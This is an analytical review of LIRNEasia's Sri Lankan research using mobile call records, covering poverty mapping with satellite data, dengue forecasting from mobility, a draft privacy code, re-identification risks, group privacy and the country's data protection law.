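Later LIRNEasia researchers added satellite data. Algama and Chandana (2023), in *Using mobile call detail records (CDRs) and remote sensing data*, first tried to build a wealth index without training the computer on poverty figures. An index based on the main pattern in the phone data identified only 6.1% of the poorest quarter of divisions, whereas a satellite index identified 45% and random choice would identify 25%.

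A score that far below chance suggests that the phone index was reversed, since principal component analysis does not determine which end of a pattern is the poor one. The index found 30% of the poorer half, so reversing the ranking would have found 70%, close to the satellite index's 71%. The phone data apparently contained useful information, but the researchers needed known poverty levels to interpret it.

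In *Informing Public Policy with Machine Learning*, Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2025) trained models on census data and reported finding 22 of the 25 poorest Divisional Secretariat divisions. They also wrote that they had "intentionally overfitted" the models to the census measures. An overfitted model fits its training data too closely, so it tends to do worse on new data.

Algama and colleagues published a more careful version in September 2026, covering 13,985 Grama Niladhari divisions, nearly the whole country. They used two operators' CDRs from 2013 to measure calling, movement, social contacts and handset type. They did not use top-up amounts, which had given LIRNEasia its best result in the first attempt. They also used satellite and map data, including night-time lights, vegetation, climate, roads and population density, and a neural network condensed each division's satellite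 images into 128 numbers.

The researchers computed an asset index from the 2012 census and labelled the 1,925 divisions below a chosen score as poor. They then trained several models to estimate each division's probability of having that label. The main model was a random forest that averaged the estimates of 1,000 decision trees. To test it, they repeatedly trained it on 80% of the Divisional Secretariat divisions and used it to rank the small divisions inside the other 20%.

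### Recall at a fixed budget

A welfare programme that can afford to help only some places doesn't need to know exactly how poor each one is. It needs to choose the right ones. Algama and colleagues therefore measured recall at a fixed budget. If a programme can afford *k* divisions,

recall at *k* = (number of the *k* poorest divisions that the model selects) ÷ *k*

Suppose a programme can help five divisions out of twenty. By the asset index, A, B, C, D and E are the poorest. The model selects A, B, C, D and K, so its recall is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. Because the budget is fixed, each of the poorest divisions that the model misses is replaced by a less poor one, as K replaces E here. Selecting five divisions at random would give an average recall of 0.25.

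With a budget to help a quarter of divisions, the random forest identified 83% of the poorest quarter (a recall of 0.830), compared with 45% (0.450) for choosing the darkest divisions on night-time satellite images. For the whole country, the budget would cover about 3,500 divisions. About 2,900 of them would be among the poorest quarter if selected using the model, compared with about 1,600 using night-time lights. These figures assume every division costs the same to help and ignore how many people live in each.

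Night-time lights are an easy baseline for a model with so many inputs to beat. The researchers also tried a simple ranking that put denser areas first, on the assumption that they were poorer. Its recall was only 0.016, far below chance, so nearly all the poorest divisions must be outside the densest quarter. Ranking the most sparsely populated divisions first might have worked much better, but the researchers did not report that test.

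A better way to judge the phone data is to compare models with and without them. The table shows the random forest's average recall.

| Areas to find | Phone and satellite data | Satellite only | Phone only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poorest 25 Divisional Secretariat divisions | 86% | 69% | 67% |
| Poorest 50 Divisional Secretariat divisions | 91% | 77% | 79% |
| Poorest 100 Grama Niladhari divisions | 55% | 44% | 34% |
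| Poorest 500 Grama Niladhari divisions | 65% | 51% | 49% |

Phone data alone did about as well as satellite data for the larger divisions but worse for the poorest 100 small ones. One reason may be that a rural base station often covers several Grama Niladhari divisions, so its records can't be assigned to just one. The combined model did best throughout, but it was also the only one of the three to use the 128 image measures, which may explain part of its lead.

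### Problems with the poverty map

The most serious problem is that the target measures assets rather than consumption, and a family can have a solid house but little to spend. Algama and colleagues compared their asset index with the official headcount index, which is based on consumption, for Divisional Secretariat divisions. Only 17 of the 25 poorest divisions by consumption were also among the 25 poorest by assets, even though both measures draw on the same census.

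The researchers did not compare the divisions the model selected with those poorest by consumption. Based on the published overlaps, a map that included 21 of the 25 asset-poorest divisions could include anywhere from 13 to 21 of the 25 poorest by consumption. A government that wanted to use the map to direct food aid or cash would need to know the actual number.

The index also misses urban poverty. All 1,925 divisions labelled poor are rural, so the models were trained without any examples of poor urban areas. They would be little use for finding the poor neighbourhoods of northern Colombo.

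Neighbouring divisions tend to be similarly poor, so a model trained on one can do well on the next without working well in unfamiliar places. Recall for the poorest quarter was 0.870 when the researchers split the small divisions at random and 0.829 when they held out whole Divisional Secretariat divisions. Prediction was harder when they held out an entire province. Recall was 0.944 within Western Province but only 0.461 in Northern Province. This fits the 2018 finding that phone use in Northern Province follows different patterns, although the researchers did not establish the cause.

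The image measures may also have given the combined model an unfair advantage. They came from a neural network, but the study's records do not show what it was trained to predict or whether its training data included the test divisions. If it was trained on those divisions' poverty labels, the leaked information would have widened the combined model's lead over the satellite-only and phone-only models, which did not use the image measures. The new test also did not reproduce some earlier results. For the poorest 100 small divisions, recall with XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, fell from 70% in the 2025 version to 54%.

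The model also makes somewhat larger errors in divisions that differ sharply from their neighbours. The average error was 10.8% higher in the third of divisions that differed most than in the third that differed least. Some of the divisions that differed most are poor pockets in prosperous areas, which a programme might overlook without a detailed map. Others are rich pockets in poor areas, and the published figure combines the two.

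Finally, the phone data are from 2013. Phone use, the network and the economy have all changed since then, so the study cannot show where Sri Lanka's poor live now. Algama and colleagues acknowledge this and say an update would need new survey data.

### Other poverty maps and possible uses

Combining sources also helped in Bangladesh, where one study found that phone and satellite data together produced better maps than phone data or night-time lights alone. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), who cite the study in their review of the field, *Poverty Mapping*, see such maps as a complement to surveys, not a replacement.

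In 2015 Blumenstock and two colleagues surveyed a sample of phone users about their wealth, linked the answers to the users' phone records, and trained a model to predict the wealth of other users. LIRNEasia could not easily do the same, because it had no way to connect survey respondents to its pseudonymised records. Its researchers had to use averages for areas, so their models can rank areas by poverty but cannot identify the poor households within them.

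This limits how a welfare programme could use the map. In 2018 Samurdhi, one of Sri Lanka's main benefit schemes, still distributed money according to self-reported income. In the World Bank paper *A Proxy Means Test for Sri Lanka*, Sebastian, Shivakumaran and colleagues (2018) developed an alternative that would estimate each household's means from characteristics that are harder to misreport. A poverty map could not replace such a test, but it could help officials decide where to send surveyors first.

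Algama and colleagues suggest a use of this kind, with current data, local consultation and a way for people to appeal. They do not report that any Sri Lankan programme has used their map. The 2025 version advised others to start with satellite data, because the legal and technical work of obtaining CDRs makes the study hard to repeat. This seems sensible for a government that needs a map soon, since satellite data alone identified 69% of the 25 asset-poorest divisions and requires no agreement with an operator.

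### Forecasting dengue

LIRNEasia's dengue work used data on people's movements more directly. The mosquitoes that carry dengue rarely travel more than a kilometre, so the virus reaches new places mainly inside infected people. Sri Lanka reported 29,777 cases in 2015 and 55,150 in 2016. If phone records could show where infected people were likely to go, health officials might have time to clear mosquito breeding sites before an outbreak.

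Dharmawardana, Lokuge and colleagues (2018), in *Predictive Model for the Dengue Incidences in Sri Lanka*, a joint study by the University of Moratuwa and LIRNEasia, explain how they turned CDRs into a measure of this risk. They used Medical Officer of Health areas, the country's smallest health districts. For each person, they estimated the time spent in another area from the share of that week's records made there. They then added up the visitors to each area *j* in week *t* and weighted them by the infection rate where they lived:

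risk to *j* in week *t* = sum over all other areas *i* of *Q*ᵢⱼ(*t*) × *I*ᵢ(*t*) ÷ *N*ᵢ

Here *Q*ᵢⱼ is the total time that residents of *i* spent in *j*, *I*ᵢ is the number of dengue cases in *i*, and *N*ᵢ is its population. If residents of one area spend 500 person-weeks in another, and 2 in every 1,000 of them have dengue, their visits add 500 × 0.002 = 1 to the second area's risk.

The measure did capture real movement. During the April new year holiday, when many people return to their home towns, it fell in Colombo and rose in rural Badulla.

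The team combined this mobility measure with weather data and past dengue cases to predict weekly cases in 2014. LIRNEasia's final report to IDRC compares early versions of the models with and without mobility.

| Model | R² without mobility | R² with mobility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epidemic model combined with machine learning | 0.203 | 0.337 |
| Neural network | 0.194 | 0.342 |
| XGBoost | 0.321 | 0.384 |
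| Support vector regression | 0.351 | 0.396 |

Adding mobility data improved every model in the table, but the best model's score rose only from 0.351 to 0.396. Its typical error fell from about 6.5 cases a week to 6.2, which would hardly change a health official's plans.

The published study's results were less favourable. Dharmawardana and colleagues forecast dengue cases four weeks ahead in five areas in and around Colombo. Adding mobility data raised their neural network's R² by 0.04 to 0.07 in Maharagama, Moratuwa and Kalutara North, but lowered it from 0.67 to 0.58 in Colombo and from 0.43 to 0.30 in Dehiwala. According to the abstract, accuracy improved on average, but the simple average of the five R² values fell slightly, from 0.414 to 0.406, and the average for their XGBoost model also fell.

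LIRNEasia later extended the work to 20 health areas and added two more ways of measuring mobility. The new models had R² values between 0.839 and 0.933, but LIRNEasia did not report how they performed without mobility, so it is unclear whether the phone data helped. The forecasts may not have become more accurate. An early random forest without mobility had an R² of 0.010 and a typical error of 8.0 cases, while the later one had an R² of 0.926 and a typical error of 8.3. R² can rise without the error falling when there is more variation to explain, as there would be if the researchers pooled large and small areas. A model could then get a high R² largely by always predicting more cases in Colombo than in a small town.

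Mobility data probably added little because dengue already circulated constantly in most of Sri Lanka. Where the virus is absent, the first infected traveller can start an outbreak, so data on arrivals are valuable. In Colombo, mosquitoes can pick up the virus from thousands of residents, so a few more infected visitors make little difference, and local weather, mosquito numbers and recent cases matter more. Dharmawardana and colleagues suggested that dengue mostly spreads out of Colombo rather than into it, which would help to explain why data on arrivals did not improve the city's forecast.

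LIRNEasia noted that few dengue mosquitoes live in the highlands and that travellers may have to reintroduce the virus there each time. By this reasoning, the phone data should have been most useful in the highlands. But the published study tested areas in and near Colombo, which had many cases to learn from.

The data would also have made it difficult to build a working warning system. Health officials recorded each case by where the patient was treated, which was not necessarily where the patient had caught the disease. The researchers had little more than a year of phone records, so they assumed that people moved in 2014 as they had in 2013. A real system would need new phone records every week, which LIRNEasia would have had to persuade the operators to supply.

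## The dispute over privacy and group harm

LIRNEasia had negotiated access to phone records with each operator separately. To make later agreements easier to reach, it drafted a code of conduct and presented it on 8 August 2014 in Negombo, north of Colombo. LIRNEasia reported that every Sri Lankan mobile operator attended, along with companies or industry representatives from India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. Samarajiva (2014) explained in *Draft Code of Conduct for Third-Party Use of Big Data* that the code covered both commercial and public uses, and that he hoped operators across the region would adopt it voluntarily.

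### The draft code

Samarajiva began with the work of Daniel Solove, an American legal scholar who argued in 2008 that privacy is too varied to define as a single thing. Solove instead listed 16 problems that people describe as violations of privacy. LIRNEasia kept the nine it thought relevant to phone records.

| Solove's group | Kept | Dropped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collecting information | Surveillance | Interrogation |
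| Processing information | Aggregation, identification, insecurity, secondary use, exclusion | None |
| Spreading information | Breach of confidentiality, disclosure, increased accessibility | Exposure, blackmail, appropriation, distortion |
| Invasion | None | Intrusion, decisional interference |

Aggregation here means combining pieces of information about one person into a profile. Secondary use means using data for an unrelated purpose without the person's consent. Exclusion means keeping people from knowing about or correcting their records.

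LIRNEasia dropped the category of exposure because Solove had limited it to information about the body and health. But phone records can reveal such information. Samarajiva himself later gave the example of location data suggesting that someone had undergone an illegal medical procedure.

Six rules covered the nine privacy problems, and a seventh covered competition. LIRNEasia's 2015 slides show how some of these rules would work in a contract between an operator and an outside user.

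| Rule | Identifiable data | Anonymised data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An ethics committee or equivalent outside reviewer must approve the purpose | Yes | No |
| The recipient takes over responsibility for keeping the data secure | Yes | No |
| The parties make their best efforts to prevent anyone from reversing the anonymisation | No | Yes |
| The contract limits the risks of giving more people access | Yes | Yes |
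| The operator treats similar users equally | Yes | Yes |

Under LIRNEasia's code, a university that asks an operator for records with phone numbers attached must state in the contract what it will do with them and get approval from an ethics committee. If the operator replaces the numbers with codes and considers the records anonymised, the university doesn't need ethics approval. It must instead promise to try to prevent re-identification, for example by joining a working group that follows the latest techniques. LIRNEasia described its own coded records as anonymised, so the code would not have required an ethics review of its research.

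The equal-treatment rule would stop an operator from giving records to one university and refusing a similar one, unless the operator lacked the resources to supply both. The rule did not protect the operator's competitors, so an operator that sold credit scores could refuse data to a start-up that wanted to sell them too.

LIRNEasia had also considered marginalisation, the harm to people left out of the data, but by November 2015 the draft still had no rule for it.

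### The case for use without consent

Samarajiva defends secondary use by pointing to how call records are made. The customer and the network produce a record together in the course of completing a call, rather than the customer filling in a form and handing it over. The operator also has to analyse these records to keep its base stations from overloading. On this view, it is hard to say which uses are secondary, or when the company should have asked for permission.

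Samarajiva concluded that the law should concentrate on what companies and researchers do with the data, since restricting collection would also restrict the phone service that produces it. A strict ban on secondary use would hurt new businesses as well as researchers, since only the operators could get round it by having customers sign a consent form when they join. He pointed to a 2014 finding by the French competition authority that the energy company GDF Suez had used customer data from its regulated business to compete unfairly in the open gas market.

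His other argument is that people can suffer from being absent from the data. He borrowed an example from Jonas Lerman, who compared a Manhattan professional with a part-time restaurant worker in Camden, New Jersey. The professional leaves a trail of data through her smartphone, bank cards and toll payments, while the restaurant worker has no phone and pays in cash. A city that plans from such data will plan for her needs and overlook his, even though nobody has invaded his privacy.

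The political scientist James Scott thought people could benefit from being hard for the state to see, because a government cannot easily manipulate people it knows little about. Samarajiva replied that those who see public policy as an imperfect way of making society fairer should want it to take everyone into account. Much of their disagreement is about whether the government means well. Samarajiva's argument is strong for planning bus routes and clinics, but weaker where people have reason to fear the state.

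The expense of obtaining individual consent also doesn't justify giving subscribers no say. An operator could let customers opt out by text message and remove their records before sharing the rest. If many people in one area opted out, the resulting maps would be less reliable there, but researchers could estimate how much less from the number of opt-outs in each area.

### Re-identification

The code's lighter rules for anonymised data make sense only if the data are anonymous. *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that coded phone records are not. It is the study that UN Global Pulse cites, and it used fifteen months of records from 1.5 million subscribers in a European country. The researchers picked random points from a person's record, each an hour and a base station, and checked whether anyone else's record contained the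 same points. Four points were enough to single out 95% of people, and two points more than half.

Making the data less precise helped little. The share of people whom the points singled out fell roughly with the one-tenth power of the resolution, so data ten times coarser would still single out about 79% as many people (10^−0.1 ≈ 0.79).

LIRNEasia's records covered far more people, which should make each person harder to single out. But Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) estimated that four points would still single out 93% of people in a data set of 60 million.

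These experiments measure how distinctive people's records are, not how often someone uses the records to identify a person. An attacker would still have to learn the four points from another source, which would be much harder for a stranger trying to identify millions of people than for a neighbour.

Samarajiva accepted that re-identification was the most serious danger to individuals from combining data. He replied that a profile of an unidentified person does that person little harm, and that replacing phone numbers with codes makes data sets harder to link. Contracts could also include a duty to prevent re-identification.

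This is a reasonable defence of giving the records to a few trusted researchers. Contracts with those researchers offer less protection if somebody steals a copy, because they don't bind the thief. Nobody can be sure that today's precautions will be enough, either. *Ethical Privacy Guidelines for Mobile*, written for researchers who measure internet traffic, notes that it is difficult to predict whether someone will re-identify supposedly anonymous records.

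The risk also depends on the analysis. For LIRNEasia's land-use study, an operator could have supplied hourly totals without any individual records, but the commuting study required following each phone.

### Closeness to state surveillance

Security services use the same kind of records. In *Bulk Data*, Samarajiva and Perera-Gomez (2018) describe how an investigator can start with one suspect's phone, list everyone the suspect has called, and then list everyone those people have called. After a crime, the police can ask for a list of every phone that used a nearby mast.

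Governments can use such techniques against protesters too. In January 2014, demonstrators in Kiev received text messages telling them they were registered as participants in a mass riot. Two mobile operators denied responsibility. Privacy International, a British campaign group, thought the sender had probably used devices that imitate a base station and collect the identities of nearby phones.

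The Kiev case partly supports the researchers' side, because it suggests that a government can track a crowd without the operators' records. A government that does want records can demand them from the operators, who know their customers' names, and LIRNEasia's coded records from 2013 would be a poor substitute.

An operator that still had its secret key could recreate the codes and match them to phone numbers, and a government could order it to do so. Research can also show officials what they could learn from records they already have access to.

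Under the draft code, operators would promise not to actively monitor their customers "except as required by applicable law", which left the state's powers unchanged. The promise applied only to operators, so LIRNEasia saw no need to include it in contracts with researchers.

Samarajiva and Perera-Gomez did not oppose bulk surveillance in principle. They rejected the proposal that police should monitor only people already under suspicion, because criminals would take care to avoid suspicion. They also recognised that bulk surveillance could suppress civil liberties and that the data could be stolen. LIRNEasia told IDRC that official secrecy was one of the biggest obstacles to studying the subject.

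LIRNEasia was meanwhile developing its own relations with state agencies. By 2017 the Sri Lankan police had given it CCTV footage to test software for counting vehicles, and LIRNEasia hoped for a longer partnership. Although counting vehicles is very different from tracking suspects, the civil war was recent, and a Tamil subscriber in Jaffna could reasonably have been more worried about such contacts than a planner in Colombo, yet had no opportunity to object.

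### Group privacy

The central disagreement is about harm to people whom nobody has identified. Linnet Taylor, who sat on LIRNEasia's advisory council, argued that anonymised data could harm groups if it reached the wrong people, according to Samarajiva's summary of her work. Taylor, Luciano Floridi and Bart van der Sloot edited *Group Privacy* (2017), which seeks to extend the right to privacy to groups.

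Floridi, a philosopher, compared people in large data sets to sardines. Each sardine may think the net is meant for it, but the fishermen want the whole shoal, so the shoal needs protection. For example, an army with a map of where an ethnic minority has settled can drive the minority out without knowing anyone's name, so removing names from the underlying records would not protect anyone.

Samarajiva agreed that groups can suffer in this way. He gave the example of American hotels that publish their total pornography sales during conventions of evangelical Christians. Even if the figures did not identify any guest, they could make evangelicals in general look like hypocrites.

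In another of Samarajiva's examples, coded location records reveal an illegal service provider. Its past customers remain anonymous, but the police close it down and future customers lose the service. He thought that whether this counted as harm depended on whether the police were pursuing criminals or people who had done nothing wrong. The answer would then depend on the country's laws. People would disagree, for example, about whether closing an illegal abortion clinic was a harm.

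Samarajiva opposed a general safeguard against identifying groups. He argued that people usually understand rights as belonging to individuals, and that international law recognises only one group right, that of peoples to self-determination. He also wrote that without group identification it would be "impossible for the modern state to function". Governments direct spending by age, sex and district, and a poverty map is useful because it gives information about everyone in an area.

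This is a good argument against banning research on groups, but not against restricting it. For example, the law could let a government use a poverty map to distribute aid but prohibit lenders from using it to refuse loans. Samarajiva thought people should deal with group harms case by case, which requires somebody to examine the cases. But under the draft code, an outside reviewer would see a project only if it used identifiable data.

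LIRNEasia's map of calling communities is a difficult case for Samarajiva's position. The map identified no one, but the researchers used it to argue that the Northern and Eastern provinces were separate communities, which bears on the Tamil claim to a homeland. His defence of targeting does not cover this use, because the map did not direct services to anyone. The map also related to self-determination, the one group right he said international law recognised.

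Taylor's argument does not settle the case either. Scholars have to be free to publish findings that a group dislikes, and letting any group veto them would be worse than the harm. The problem here was the weak evidence, which an outside review, ideally including people from both provinces, might have caught before publication.

LIRNEasia's maps of visitors to the Nallur festival in Jaffna are easier to defend. They could help officials plan buses and sanitation. They could also help a security service watch a mainly Tamil crowd. But the festival takes place every year at a known site, and the maps were based on records of a past event, so the authorities would have learned little from them that they could not see for themselves.

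The risk would be much greater with live data on an unannounced protest. The 2014 draft distinguished live from historical data, but the example rules LIRNEasia presented depended only on whether the data were identifiable. A stricter rule for live data would have addressed some of Taylor's concern without preventing anyone from making poverty maps.

### What became of the code

LIRNEasia took its proposals to the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity, an intergovernmental telecommunications body. LIRNEasia wrote a discussion paper in ordinary language, held a workshop and had the rules drafted as legal text, but the Telecommunity showed little interest. LIRNEasia had also planned to help governments and operators develop their own rules, but had made that work conditional on the talks with the Telecommunity, so it stalled as well.

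The later version, LIRNEasia's *Code of practice for the secondary use of mobile network big data* (2018), also covered how to store data and who was accountable for it. LIRNEasia's account of this work to IDRC does not mention any operator that adopted the code. GSMA, the operators' association, had its own code of conduct for using phone data for social good by September 2018, according to its *Data privacy and security* (2018), so an operator that wanted a voluntary code could take one from its own industry.

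### Sri Lanka's data protection law

As of early December 2026, the core duties in Sri Lanka's *Personal Data Protection Act, No. 9 of 2022* are due to become binding on 1 January 2027, according to Daily FT's *Data protection compliance regime takes effect on 1 Jan. 2027* (2026). The Act originally required its main provisions to start by March 2025. Two days before that deadline, the Cabinet approved a bill to amend it, and the Ministry of Digital Economy's *Cabinet nod for Personal Data Protection Amendment Bill* (2025) described the changes as essential before the Act came into operation. The *Personal Data Protection (Amendment) Act, No. 22 of 2025* then removed the deadline and let the minister choose the dates.

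The Act's rules on secondary use largely match Samarajiva's position. The Act treats scientific research and statistics as compatible with the purpose for which a company first collected the data, as long as the company protects the data properly. It also allows longer storage for research. The operator would still need a legal ground, which need not be consent. It would also have to limit the data to what the research needed and give customers clear information about the processing.

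The Act applies only to personal data. It lists pseudonymisation separately from anonymisation among the ways to protect such data, which suggests that coded phone records would still count as personal. If so, a research institute could not avoid the Act by calling them anonymised.

LIRNEasia also could not easily leave responsibility to the operator. An organisation that processes data for a company must follow the company's written instructions. If it decides the purpose and methods itself, it takes on the full duties of a controller, the Act's term for whoever is in charge of the processing. LIRNEasia chose its own research questions, so it would probably be a controller. It might have to appoint a data protection officer and assess the risks in advance, and the Data Protection Authority could demand to see the assessment. The 2025 amendment removed the requirement to consult the authority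 beforehand in some cases. If LIRNEasia sent the records to a foreign university, the university would generally have to make binding commitments to protect them.

Subscribers may have to wait longer for the rights to see their records and to object to some kinds of processing. These rights are in Part II of the Act, which Daily FT does not list among the provisions starting in January. Even when they apply, a controller may refuse a request if it cannot establish who is making it. Researchers who have only codes for subscribers often couldn't establish this, so a subscriber who wanted to be left out would probably have to ask the operator before it shared the data.

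The Act gives these rights to individuals and has no comparable provision for groups. It would apply while researchers worked with people's call records, but probably not to a finished map showing only the number of calls between base stations. Researchers could still publish a conclusion about Tamil or Sinhalese areas without asking anyone from those areas to review it.
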